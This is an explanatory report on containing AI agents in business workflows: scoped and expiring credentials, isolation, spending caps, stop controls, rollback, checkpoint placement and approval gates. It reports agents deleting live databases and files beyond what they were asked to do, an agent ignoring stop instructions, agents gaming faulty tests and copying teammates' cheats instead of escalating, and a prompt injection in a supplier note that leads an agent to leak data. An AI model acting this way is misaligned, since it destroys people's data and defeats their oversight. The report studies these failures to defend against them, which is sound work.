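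Separate identities do little good if the agents share a key or the key never changes. A thief who copies the key can act as the agent, and software that looks for unusual behaviour may not detect this. Standards are also incomplete. IMDA notes that current systems assume one individual per login and have difficulty with agents that serve several people or create other agents. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a draft paper in February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), and still invites comments through its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

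Expiry limits how long a stolen or forgotten permission can be used. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose agent runs its monthly payroll, has its human resources director issue a new authorisation before each run. The authorisation states which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, and covers only that month's payroll. The token at PocketOS, by contrast, was long-lived and stored on a computer's disk.

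Setting a permission to expire doesn't work if software checks the permission only once. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a system may check at start-up and keep relying on the result after the permission has expired. Checking again at every action is safer. Expiry also doesn't prevent mistakes made while the permission is valid, and the PocketOS agent made its mistake in only nine seconds.

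### Delegated rights

An agent often has more access than some of the people who use it. If it acts on anyone's request, a junior employee can get it to do something they could not do themselves. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the attack on the procurement agent as an example. In a separate scenario about harmful agent behaviour, it describes an agent that installs security updates and can write to any file. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, which may have contained evidence of an attack.

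IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have. A system can enforce this by allowing an action only if both the agent and the user have permission for it. If the agent passes the work to a second agent, all three must have permission, so handing work on can never add a permission. A sales representative who asks the invoice agent to change a supplier's bank details would be refused, because sales staff cannot change them.

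Companies can test whether access limits work. According to IMDA, the consultancy Knovel logged in to a property company's agent system through seven accounts with different access rights. It asked increasingly indirect questions about information those accounts were not supposed to see, such as a particular hotel's revenue, and compared the answers with those given to authorised users.

The rule would not have protected PocketOS, because Crane had the right to delete his own database and the agent never exceeded his rights. Delegation limits should therefore be combined with least privilege, particularly when the user is a senior manager or an administrator. Delegation limits are also hard to apply to an agent that starts on a timer, since no user is making a request. Such an agent needs a fixed set of permissions approved by the workflow's owner.

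### Isolated environments

An isolated environment lets an agent run code and make mistakes without affecting live systems. PocketOS's staging environment was only partly isolated, because the agent there could read a token for the live system and send requests to Railway. A properly isolated environment contains no live credentials and has no network route to live systems. Giving test and live resources different names also helps, although names alone do not block requests.

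Three months later, another developer lost data in a similar way. In *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), Antipov (2026) reports that an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data.

A test environment is hard to keep isolated because useful tests need realistic data and connections. Each connection may give the agent a way out, and agents have sometimes left their test environments. The company can test the invoice agent with invented suppliers and a dummy payment service that records requests but moves no money.

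### Caps on spending and speed

Caps limit the damage an agent can do through actions it is allowed to take. Suppose a company lets its agent pay up to $10,000 per invoice without approval and make up to 100 payments an hour. If something goes wrong and nobody notices for eight hours, the agent could pay out up to $8 million (100 × 8 × $10,000).

A cap on the daily total reduces the possible loss considerably. If the company normally pays 500 invoices a day averaging $600, or $300,000 in total, a cap one-fifth higher would limit the day's loss to $360,000. However, genuine invoices will have to wait on an unusually busy day unless someone raises the cap.

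Terminal 3 sets its payroll ceiling in much the same way, at total base salaries plus a margin. The company says that secure hardware blocks any transfer above the ceiling and records the attempt. However, it is describing its own system and gives no figures for how often transfers have been blocked.

A cap applies equally to genuine and fraudulent payments, so a thief who takes $5,000 a day would stay well within the limits above. Rate limits, which IMDA suggests for preventing excessive tool use, would not have prevented the damage at PocketOS, because the agent did all of it with one request.

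### Stopping a run

Summer Yue tried to stop her OpenClaw agent from her phone. Over about three minutes she asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, and then twice told it to stop. The agent kept deleting emails until she ran to the computer hosting it. Her messages were just more text for the model to process, and it had already lost her first instruction.

A reliable stop control works outside the model. It can end the program, cancel the agent's credentials or block its requests before they reach other systems. Cancelling credentials is usually the safest first step, because ending one program may leave copies of the agent or queued requests running elsewhere. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advises organisations to have ways to halt agents. The people on duty also need to know where the control is and have the authority to use it.

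People are often too slow to stop an agent that is doing damage. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Software has to stop a run that fast. IMDA suggests alerts that fire when an agent attempts something unauthorised or repeats a tool call too often, with the more serious alerts pausing the agent until a person has reviewed what happened. A limit of 20 deletions a minute, for instance, would have paused that agent almost immediately.

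Stopping an agent halfway through a task can create problems. If the invoice agent stops after sending a payment but before recording it, it may pay the same invoice again when restarted. To prevent this, the company can give every payment a unique reference and have the payment system refuse duplicates. The company also needs clerks who can process urgent invoices by hand while the agent is off.

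### Staging changes and protecting backups

A change is easiest to undo before it takes effect. In what Safin and Balta call "write staging", the agent prepares a draft, and the official record changes only when someone commits it. For example, a new bank account number can sit in a pending field that the payment system does not use. The agent must not be able to commit its own draft, and every route to the record must go through staging. Railway's 48-hour delay failed at PocketOS because it covered one route but not another.

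After a faulty change has taken effect, a company may need rollback, which means returning the system to its state before the change. For a database, this usually requires a backup. The agent's credentials should not work on the backups, and no single command should be able to destroy both the backups and the original. Staff should also practise restoring them. Crane did not know that Railway's offsite copies existed, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover his data.

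The age of the latest backup determines how much work is lost. A company with nightly backups can lose up to a day of records, whereas PocketOS initially had to restore from a backup that was three months old.

An organisation also cannot roll back other companies' systems. After Crane restored the old backup, some of PocketOS's newer customers no longer had accounts in its database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. He expected sorting this out to take weeks.

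### Compensating for steps that cannot be reversed

Database researchers have long had a method for work that spans several steps and cannot simply be rolled back. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described it in 1987 and called such a sequence a saga. Each step *T* has a matching compensating action *C*, which makes up for its effects as far as possible. If a saga has steps *T*₁ to *T*ₙ and fails after step *j*, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

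*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The saga therefore either finishes or compensates for everything it has done. Compensation does not restore the original state exactly. For instance, a hotel can refund a cancelled booking, but it may already have turned another guest away.

For the invented company's invoice workflow, the compensating actions might be these:

| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
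|---|---|---|
| Match the invoice to an order | Remove the match and redo it | Nothing, if no payment has gone out |
| Change the bank details | Restore the previous account number | Payments already sent to the wrong account |
| Schedule the payment | Cancel it or, once the money has left, ask for it back or deduct it from the next invoice | The loss, if the recipient refuses |
| Write to the supplier | Send a correction | Anything the supplier did after reading the first letter |

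The payment is harder to undo. If the agent paid an honest supplier twice, the company can deduct the extra amount from the next invoice. If it paid a fraudster, the company has no later invoice to deduct from, and the bank may not be able to recover the money. Compensation is therefore a reasonable safeguard against ordinary mistakes but a poor one against fraud, so the company should rely on checking changes to bank details before it pays.

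The steps that are hardest to compensate for should come as late as possible, after every check that could fail. The agent should write to the supplier only after the payment has gone through, so that it doesn't have to send a correction if the payment is cancelled.

Compensating in strict reverse order can be dangerous where fraud is involved. The company would restore the supplier's real account number only after dealing with the letter and the payment, and another payment might go to the thief in the meantime. The company should block all payments to that supplier before it starts compensating.

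A programmer should write the compensating actions in advance so the agent does not have to invent them. Abdelwahab observes that an agent that has made a mistake tends to keep going and can make things worse while trying to fix it. A compensating action can also fail, for example if the bank's system is down. The software should then retry if that is safe, and otherwise pass the case to a clerk with a list of what it has and has not undone.

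### The cost of tight limits

Limits take work to maintain. If a company has 30 agents with eight permissions each, and every permission expires monthly, someone has to renew 240 permissions a month. At five minutes each, that takes 20 hours. Renewing them all automatically would save the time but remove most of the benefit of having them expire. A sensible compromise might be to automatically renew low-risk permissions that the agent has used recently, and have the owner review the rest.

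Tight limits also block legitimate work. A new supplier may send invoices in a format that the agent's tools reject, or an urgent payment may exceed the daily cap on a Friday evening. Safin and Balta note that an agent under too many constraints is of little practical use, and that adding a staging step to a system that lacks one slows the work. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners nevertheless recommend putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency for now. They also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks without sensitive data, which would rule out many of the uses companies are already pursuing.

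Staff who find the limits too inconvenient may get round them by sharing a more powerful password, approving a broad permission "just for today" or switching off the isolated environment. People seldom report this, so it is hard to know how common it is. Staff can also easily get round limits without meaning to break a rule. At PocketOS, according to Abdelwahab, the quickest way to create a token produced one with more access than the work required.

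According to IMDA, when Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) introduced coding agents, it first limited them to its own employees and lower-risk systems, with no connections to outside tools. It later planned to allow approved connections, but its original design required developers to run complicated software on their own machines. Where possible, GovTech replaced this with the isolated environments built into the coding tools. It also let developers choose an isolated environment in which the agent could run some commands without constantly asking for approval.

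## How errors build up over many steps and where to place checkpoints

Limits on access reduce the damage an agent can do, but an agent can stay within them and still get its work wrong. In a workflow of many steps, one early mistake can spoil everything that follows. A checkpoint, where a person or a program checks the work before the next step begins, can catch the mistake sooner. Checks take time and money, so an organisation has to decide how many it needs and where to put them.

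### The chance that every step succeeds

Suppose an agent gets each step wrong with probability *e*, and a mistake in one step makes a mistake in the next neither more nor less likely. The agent gets one step right with probability 1 − *e*, two steps with probability (1 − *e*) × (1 − *e*), and all *n* steps with probability

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

This falls quickly as the number of steps grows:

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 36 steps | 100 steps |
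|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 70% | 37% |
| 2% | 82% | 48% | 13% |
| 5% | 60% | 16% | 0.6% |

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time therefore has slightly less than an even chance of completing 36 steps without a mistake. To complete all 36 correctly 95% of the time, it could make only about one mistake in 700 steps.

In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They gave the model 100 chains of 16 calculations. For each calculation, it had to multiply the previous result by a given number, add another and keep the last 16 digits. The model's error rate in earlier trials was 4.9% per step, so the formula predicted a 0.951¹⁶, or 44.8%, chance of completing a chain correctly. The model got 51 chains right. Chance could easily produce a gap of six percentage points in 100 runs.

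The task suited the formula unusually well, because a wrong number at any step normally makes the final answer wrong and nothing later in the chain reveals the mistake. Even so, the error rate varied sharply across the chain, so the average was a poor guide to any particular step, although it predicted the overall result well.

The number of steps also depends on how the developer divides the work. In another test, Zhao and colleagues linked 16 maths problems so that each needed the answer to an earlier one. When GPT-6 Astra received the whole chain in a single request, it got 65 of 70 final answers right. When the harness gave it one problem at a time and had each answer checked, it got all 70 right, but this required about two and a half times as much input text. Dividing a task into more steps does not necessarily make it less reliable, because the developer can add a check at each division.

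### When errors are not independent

A single error rate for a whole organisation is of little use because success varies so much by type of task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own coding agents perform in AI research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

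The same article reports that in October the agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. If mistakes occurred at a constant rate and always ruined the result, doubling the length of a task would square its chance of success, and 46% would fall to about 21%. The actual rate was well above that, probably because the agents repaired some of their mistakes, as a coding agent can when a program fails and displays an error message. But researchers may also delegate only those long tasks that agents are suited to. OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegate may have affected its comparison with March, when the two rates were 23% and 13%.

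The formula can also be too pessimistic when some tasks are easy and others hard. Suppose half of the invented company's invoices are tidy, with an error rate of 1% per step, and half are messy, with a rate of 8.8%. The average is 4.9%, as in the calculation test. Over 16 steps, the agent would succeed with 85% of the tidy invoices and 23% of the messy ones, or 54% overall, compared with the 45% the formula gives for the average rate. The company would do better to spend its checking time on the messy invoices than to spread it evenly.

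Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely, especially when agents learn from each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code always failed. The instructions forbade the agents to get round the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated too, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work.

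Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Errors in a system like this cluster. If ten agents each had an independent 4% chance of cheating, all ten would stay honest about two times in three, and teams with several cheating agents would be rare. When one agent's cheating is accepted and most of the others copy it, the team's work is more likely to be either entirely sound or mostly bad.

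Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Removing rejected work from the record may be safer, although Vaid did not test this. Warnings from an honest agent helped most when the system had not already accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label in the record, and 82% cheated if it was marked as accepted. Organisations should therefore check work before it enters a record that other agents use.

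The experiments also support restarting with a fresh agent after a failed check. When agents that had seen a cheat accepted moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rate was 39%. Restoring earlier files but keeping the conversation may therefore leave an agent more likely to cheat than a fresh one.

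These rates apply to a narrow setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and most of the 20,111 agents used one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating could still spread in a similar way in the invoice workflow. If one agent skips the check of a supplier's record and the log shows the payment as successful, other agents that read the log could skip the check too.

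### How often to check

Frequent checks take more resources, but they leave less work to redo when something is wrong. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for this trade-off in a task of *n* steps with a check after every *k* steps. If a check finds a mistake, the agent goes back to the last checkpoint and repeats all *k* steps.

The agent completes a stretch of *k* steps without a mistake with probability (1 − *e*)ᵏ, so it needs on average 1 ÷ (1 − *e*)ᵏ attempts. Each attempt costs *k* steps of work plus one check, which costs as much as *c* steps. There are *n* ÷ *k* stretches, so the expected total cost is

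*T*(*k*) = (*n*/*k*)(*k* + *c*)(1 − *e*)⁻ᵏ

Take a task of 36 steps with an error rate of 2%, where a check costs as much as ten steps:

| Steps between checks | Stretches | Average attempts at each | Total cost, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 1.02 | 404 |
| 6 | 6 | 1.13 | 108 |
| 12 | 3 | 1.27 | 84 |
| 18 | 2 | 1.44 | 81 |
| 36 | 1 | 2.07 | 95 |

Checking after every step takes about five times as much effort as checking every 18 steps, because nearly all of the effort goes into the checks. With a single check at the end, the agent has to repeat the whole task slightly more than half the time. Checking every 12 steps and every 18 steps take such similar effort that a company does not need to find the exact best interval.

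To find the interval with the lowest cost, set the derivative of *T*(*k*) to zero. For small error rates, this gives approximately

*k*(*k* + *c*) = *c*/*e*

When checks take little work and errors are rare, *c* is small compared with *k*, so the best interval is about √(*c*/*e*). J. W. Young found the same square-root rule for saving progress in long computer calculations. In the example, the rule gives 22 steps instead of the exact 17.8, because each check takes as much work as ten steps, which is not small compared with the interval.

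Because of the square root, a company that switches to a model that makes half as many mistakes should lengthen the interval between checks by only about 40%. The error rate would have to fall to a quarter of its previous level before the company could check half as often.

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on their 16-step calculations, using a checking program that made no mistakes. They assumed that a check took as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps. The formula correctly predicted that, of the intervals they tried, checking every 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively would take the least total work. In a separate test, they fixed a decision rule in advance, with a target of at most 10% failures, and the rule gave a check every four steps. On 100 new chains, this policy had one failure and took the least work of those that met the target.

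### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, that a check finds every mistake, and that the agent can go back and redo the rejected work completely. It also assumes that checking a long stretch takes no more effort than checking a short one.

The assumption about how much work a check takes was reasonable in the calculation tests, because a program could combine several multiplications and additions into one before the check. A clerk usually can't do this, and has to read more to review 18 steps than to review six. If the work of checking rises in exact proportion to the number of steps, checking after every step is best, because waiting doesn't reduce the total work of checking and leaves more to redo after an error.

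Most reviews probably fall between these extremes. Opening the case and finding the documents takes a fixed amount of time, while reading the agent's work takes longer with each extra step. Say the fixed part takes as long as doing four steps, and reading a step takes half as long as doing it. At the same 2% error rate, the best interval between checkpoints then falls from about 18 steps to about 10.

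Real checks also miss mistakes and reject good work. For a check after each step, with another attempt whenever it rejects the result, Zhao and colleagues calculate the chance that an accepted step is wrong. If the check passes a share *m* of wrong steps and rejects a share *f* of correct ones, that chance is

*em* ÷ [*em* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

If 2% of steps contain a mistake, a check that misses 30% of mistakes and rejects 5% of correct steps reduces the error rate among accepted steps to 0.64%. The chance of completing 36 steps without a mistake then rises from 48% to 79%. A second check of the same quality on every step would raise it to 93%, but only if the two checks tend to miss different mistakes, and two copies of the same model may tend to miss the same ones.

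### A check before every irreversible action

The formula counts the work that must be redone after an error, but redoing work cannot recover a payment that has gone to the wrong account. Suppose the company checks every 18 steps and the agent sends a payment at step 12. If each step has a 2% chance of error, there is a 22% chance that the agent has made a mistake by then. The check at step 18 may find the mistake, but only after the payment has gone out.

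An irreversible action therefore needs a check immediately before it, whatever interval the formula gives. The check has to cover everything since the last checkpoint that could make the action wrong, such as a change to the supplier's account. It should also come after the last step that could introduce a mistake, because an agent that takes four more steps between the check and the payment has an 8% chance of making a new one.

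The company can sometimes do this by moving an existing check instead of adding one. In a 36-step task with one payment at step 20, it can move the check from step 18 to just before step 20, at almost no extra cost. A script can carry out the check for small payments, so a person does not have to do every one.

A delay can achieve the same thing by making the action reversible for a while. If the bank holds payments until the evening and lets the company cancel them, one check late in the afternoon can cover the whole day's payments.

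### When a review is worth its cost

For a single step, a company can compare the expected cost with and without a review. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful and *L* the loss if a harmful action goes ahead. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*.

With a review, the company pays the cost of reviewing, *R*, every time. If the reviewer's detection rate is *d*, harmful actions still get through with probability *p*(1 − *d*). The reviewer also stops a share *a* of acceptable actions by mistake, and each of these false alarms costs *F* in delay and extra work. The expected cost is then

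*R* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*aF*

This is lower than *pL* when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *R* + (1 − *p*)*aF*

A checkpoint is worthwhile only if the chance of harm, multiplied by the loss and the detection rate, exceeds the cost of reviewing plus the expected cost of false alarms.

The earlier estimate for false changes of bank details was a $200,000 loss 9 times in 10,000. Suppose a clerk who costs $40 an hour needs 15 minutes to telephone the supplier and confirm a change, so a review costs $10. The clerk catches 80% of false changes but also stops 5% of honest ones, and each false alarm costs $100 to sort out. The left side is 0.0009 × $200,000 × 0.8, or $144. The right side is $10 plus about $5 for false alarms, so on average a review prevents losses of nearly ten times its cost.

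The 80% detection rate is an assumption, and real reviewers may do much worse, but the review would break even at about 8%. The chance of fraud is also hard to estimate, but with 50 changes a month, the review would still pay for itself if the company expected only one false change every 17 years.

Checking every match between an invoice and an order would probably cost more than it saves. The average loss is $0.72 per match, which is the cost of only 65 seconds of a clerk's time, and comparing two documents properly probably takes longer.

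The same calculation shows when to stop adding reviewers. After the first clerk has caught 80% of the false changes, the remaining risk is about $36 per change. A second, equally good clerk would avoid about $29 of that, which is more than the $15 cost. A third would avoid less than $6, so adding one would not be worthwhile. The second clerk is worth the money only if they contact the supplier separately, since a clerk who relies on the first one's notes will tend to repeat the same mistakes.

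The inequality is based on averages, so it suits losses the company can absorb. A small firm that could not survive losing $200,000 has good reason to review changes even if review costs slightly more than it is expected to save.

### Choosing which steps to check

The harm from a mistake in an early step can be hard to estimate because it depends on how later steps handle the mistake. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured this by introducing mistakes into AI workflows and comparing the final answers. They changed a step's instructions, removed information it should have received or replaced its output with a faulty one. They based the mix of mistakes on earlier research on how multi-agent systems fail, and collected more than 15,000 runs from over 100 workflows.

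Mistakes in the last step did the most damage, since no later step could correct them. Mistakes in the first step did the second most, because misreading the original request can affect everything that follows. Mistakes in the middle did the least because later steps often repaired them, although middle steps that combined several inputs were more vulnerable than others.

Sherlock, the system Ro and colleagues built, checks the last step, then the first, then the middle steps with the most inputs, until it has used up the budget for checks. This order produced more accurate results than checking random or evenly spaced steps with the same budget. The complete system, which also chooses a suitable kind of check for each step, improved accuracy by an average of 18.3% over workflows without checks. Its checks cost 26% less than those of a system that searches for a good design by trial and error.

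Being selective about which steps to check matters because, in the tests, an AI check of a single answer cost up to 53 times as much as producing it, and some checks reduced accuracy. Sherlock lets later steps start while a check is still running, and discards their results if the check changes the answer substantially. This cut the time to a fully checked result by up to 48.7%.

Ro and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, for most of the work, and a current model might repair more of its own mistakes. Their measure covers only the damage a mistake does once it happens, so a company still needs to know how often each step goes wrong.

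A more serious limitation for business workflows is that the test tasks were maths, coding and following instructions, where only the final answer counted. In the invoice workflow, Sherlock's order would rank the closing email to the supplier first, the reading of the invoice second, and the change of bank details, a middle step, lower, although a mistake there could cost $200,000. The order is therefore more useful for steps that only produce information for later steps. Similarly, a workflow should run ahead of a check only while it can still discard everything it has done.

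### Fixed checkpoints, escalation and approval of the plan

A company also has to decide when the workflow should stop for a person to review it. The workflow can stop at the same step every time, only in unusual cases, or before the work begins so that someone can approve the agent's plan.

| Type of checkpoint | When the workflow stops | When it is most useful | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
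| Fixed checkpoint | Every time it reaches a certain step | The step is always risky | Mistakes that a reviewer overlooks among many routine cases |
| Triggered escalation | When a rule or the agent's own assessment calls for it | Most cases are routine and the risky ones are recognisable | Mistakes that look ordinary |
| Approval of the plan | Before the agent starts to act | The task is new or easy to misunderstand | Mistakes in carrying out the plan, and false information that arrives later |

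Safin and Balta describe a public organisation that replaced a fixed checkpoint with escalation. Its agent reads incoming documents, decides which department should handle each one and emails it there with a summary. In the original design, an expert would have approved every document before the agent sent it. The designers dropped this requirement as the software that classifies the documents became more accurate. The agent now sends documents by itself unless the software's confidence falls below a set level, in which case an expert decides.

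This was a sensible place to relax control, because an employee who receives the wrong document can send it on. Safin and Balta explain the reasoning behind the change but do not say how many documents went to the wrong department before or after it, so their example does not show how well it worked.

Escalating only unclear cases can make review worthwhile when checking every case would cost more than it saves. If a clerk takes five minutes to check each of the invoice agent's 10,000 monthly matches, checking them all would cost about $33,000 and prevent at most $7,200 in losses. If a rule instead picks out 300 unclear matches that include ten of the 12 wrong ones, checking those would cost $1,000, and a clerk who caught eight of the ten would save $4,800. The other four wrong matches, two missed by the rule and two by the clerk, would still cost $2,400.

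The trigger has to recognise risky cases. An agent's own doubts can help with illegible invoices or conflicting documents, but a convincing forgery may not raise any. Agents may also fail to escalate a problem they have found. Vaid told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task, but many cheated instead. The most important triggers are safer in the surrounding software, for example as a rule that sends every first payment to a new account to a clerk. For changes of bank details, where the inequality supports reviewing every case, a fixed checkpoint is better still.

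Approving the plan catches misunderstandings before the agent has spent time on them. Safin and Balta describe a similar check in a system that helps people find public funding. Before it searches, the system shows the applicant its summary of their project, including the location and the amount of money they need, so that they can correct it. This takes the applicant little time and prevents a search based on the wrong facts. Checking this early fits Sherlock's finding that mistakes in the first step are especially damaging.

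Approving a plan is a weaker safeguard against problems that arise after the approval. The head of accounts payable might reasonably approve a plan that includes updating a supplier's bank details when the supplier asks. A fraudster posing as the supplier might then email to ask for a change, and the review of the plan could not have caught this. The company would still need a fixed checkpoint where the agent changes bank details, and software that stops the agent if it departs from the approved plan.

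## How an approval gate works in software and how it fails

An approval gate on changes to bank details protects the company only if the software acts on the clerk's decision. The software has to hold the change while the clerk decides, make exactly that change if they approve it, and leave the record unchanged if they reject it. Any of these steps can fail even when the screen shows that the clerk made a decision.

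### One approval from start to finish

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its toolkit for building agents, describes a typical sequence. In the invoice workflow, it would run as follows:

1. The model asks to run a tool with exact values, such as the supplier's number and the new account number.
2. The program checks whether this call needs approval. The developer can require approval for every use of a tool, or write a rule that depends on the values, such as one that holds any email with "refund" in its subject line.
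3. If no earlier decision covers the call, the program pauses the run and lists the agent, the tool and the values.
4. The program saves the run, so nothing has to keep running while the clerk decides.
5. The clerk approves or rejects the call, and the program records the decision.
6. The program reloads the run, which continues with the call allowed or refused.

Cloudflare, which sells a service for running such workflows, says its approval gates can hold a task for months. During that time an organisation may change the agent's model, instructions or tools, so OpenAI advises storing a version marker with each saved run.

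Resuming can also repeat work. In LangGraph, a toolkit from the company LangChain, a resumed run restarts the step from its beginning, not from the line where it paused. If that step emailed the supplier before asking for approval, the supplier gets a second email. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or make them safe to repeat.

If the clerk is unreachable or the approval system breaks down, IMDA recommends that the software refuse the action by default.

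A decision also has a scope. In OpenAI's toolkit, an ordinary approval covers one call, but the developer can turn it into a standing approval for later calls. A standing approval for changes of bank details would effectively remove the gate. In CodeBuddy, the coding agent that Tencent described to IMDA, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. If a later command resembles a permitted one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again.

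### What a request should show

A harmful action can look harmless when an approval request shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the request doesn't show what the file contains.

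Eighty volunteers tested four versions of the approval screen, 20 for each version. Each person decided whether to approve 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Acceptable requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
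| The user's original instructions and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect of the steps | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Rearranging those facts may have helped further, but the study had too few participants to rule out no difference. When the violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the last two screens.

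The facts on the approval screen should come from a record of what the agent did, because the agent's own account may be wrong. Software that works from such a record can still miss things. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that detected 107 of 120 violations in a separate test. They therefore recommend linking every statement on the screen to its evidence and showing any gaps.

For a change of bank details, a good request might contain:

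- **The exact effect.** The old and new account numbers, and the payments due to go to the new account this week.
- **The evidence.** The supplier's email, whether its address matches the one on file, and the telephone number in the contract.
- **What cannot be undone.** Any payments sent to the new account, which the company may be unable to recover.
- **The alternatives.** The clerk can keep the old account, or hold the payments until someone has reached the supplier.

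This is still short enough to follow IMDA's advice against showing people long logs or raw data. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes "approve" and "reject" buttons as the minimum, and some products also let the person attach comments or changes. IMDA suggests requiring a written reason for high-risk decisions. If the clerk corrects the account number, the software should treat the result as a new request, because the old approval was for a different action.

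### Tying the decision to the action

A log entry that reads "Alice approved" does not identify what she approved, as Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, point out. They propose a separate component that alone holds the password for the irreversible action. Before acting, it checks that:

- the run passed through the required gate on the path it actually took
- the company's approval policy is the version under which the decision was made
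- the item is identical to the one the reviewer approved
- any reused or automated decision meets the policy's conditions

The separate password is essential because an invoice agent that can log in to the payment system itself can pay without going through the gate. The PocketOS agent deleted a database in a similar way, using a token it had found.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the first check on 999 artificial workflow plans, and it correctly accepted or rejected all of them. They have not compared the design with a working approval system. A valid record shows only that someone approved a specific action based on specific evidence, and the approval may have been a mistake.

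Their study also shows that review decisions are hard to reuse. Reusing a decision only when the circumstances matched exactly would have avoided 0.9% of past reviews of agent-written code. For machine translations, they tried a looser rule that let short passages on low-risk subjects skip review if they passed automatic checks. Human reviewers had edited about 63% of the additional passages this rule would have let through, although some edits may have been stylistic.

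In real products, software sometimes takes actions that do not match what was approved. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories about flaws that the makers of three agent products had since fixed. In 12 of the 17 cases, the software did something the approval did not cover, even though nothing had changed since the decision.

### Two duties of a gate

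Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, define two duties that an approval system has to meet:

- **Refusal safety.** Rejected work must not happen, even if the agent reverses it afterwards.
- **Bounded authorization completeness.** Approved work must be finished within a set limit, such as a number of turns, provided that it is still authorised and possible and that any conditions still hold.

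At any moment, the work still owed is

*P* = *A* \ *D*

where *A* is the set of actions that the latest decision authorises, *D* is the set already completed, and the backslash means "without". If the clerk approves a change for one supplier and rejects a change for another, the software has to complete the first and prevent the second.

The second duty can matter as much for safety as the first. If a clerk approves cancelling a fraudulent payment and the software loses that approval, the payment still goes through.

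An approval gate has to block rejected actions and let approved ones through, and measuring only one of these duties can make a useless gate look perfect. In 100 of the researchers' cases, a system that refused everything would have prevented all 100 rejected actions but completed none of the approved ones. A system that did everything would have completed all the approved actions, but also all the rejected ones.

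### Where decisions get lost

Deng and colleagues looked for failures in the model that requests the action, the framework that pauses and resumes the run, and the workflow that sends each decision down the right path.

In a test, three models each handled 100 customer service cases from an online shop twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. No model carried out a rejected action in the 300 rejection runs. In the 300 approval runs, seven approved requests remained unfinished: four with GPT-6.1-Sol, three with Claude Haiku 5.5 and none with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In one, the model cancelled the first of two orders and then asked again about the second, which the customer had already approved. In another, the model found a price difference and asked for confirmation, which may well have been right.

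In a further 3,300 approval runs, 68 requests, or about 2%, went unfinished. Restating the exact action in the approval raised GPT-6.1-Sol's completions on the same tasks from 142 out of 150 to all 150. But the gain came from only three tasks, and Claude Haiku 5.5 showed no clear benefit.

*Human Feedback in Flows*, from the agent framework CrewAI, describes a feature that pauses a run, shows a person the output and can use their feedback to choose the next step. In the version that Deng and colleagues tested, 336 of 672 approved actions never ran. The software saved the approval but, after certain pauses involving parallel branches or routing steps, did not put the approved step back in the queue. All 672 rejections held, so a company that tested only rejections would have missed the fault. After the researchers repaired the queue, all 672 approved actions ran.

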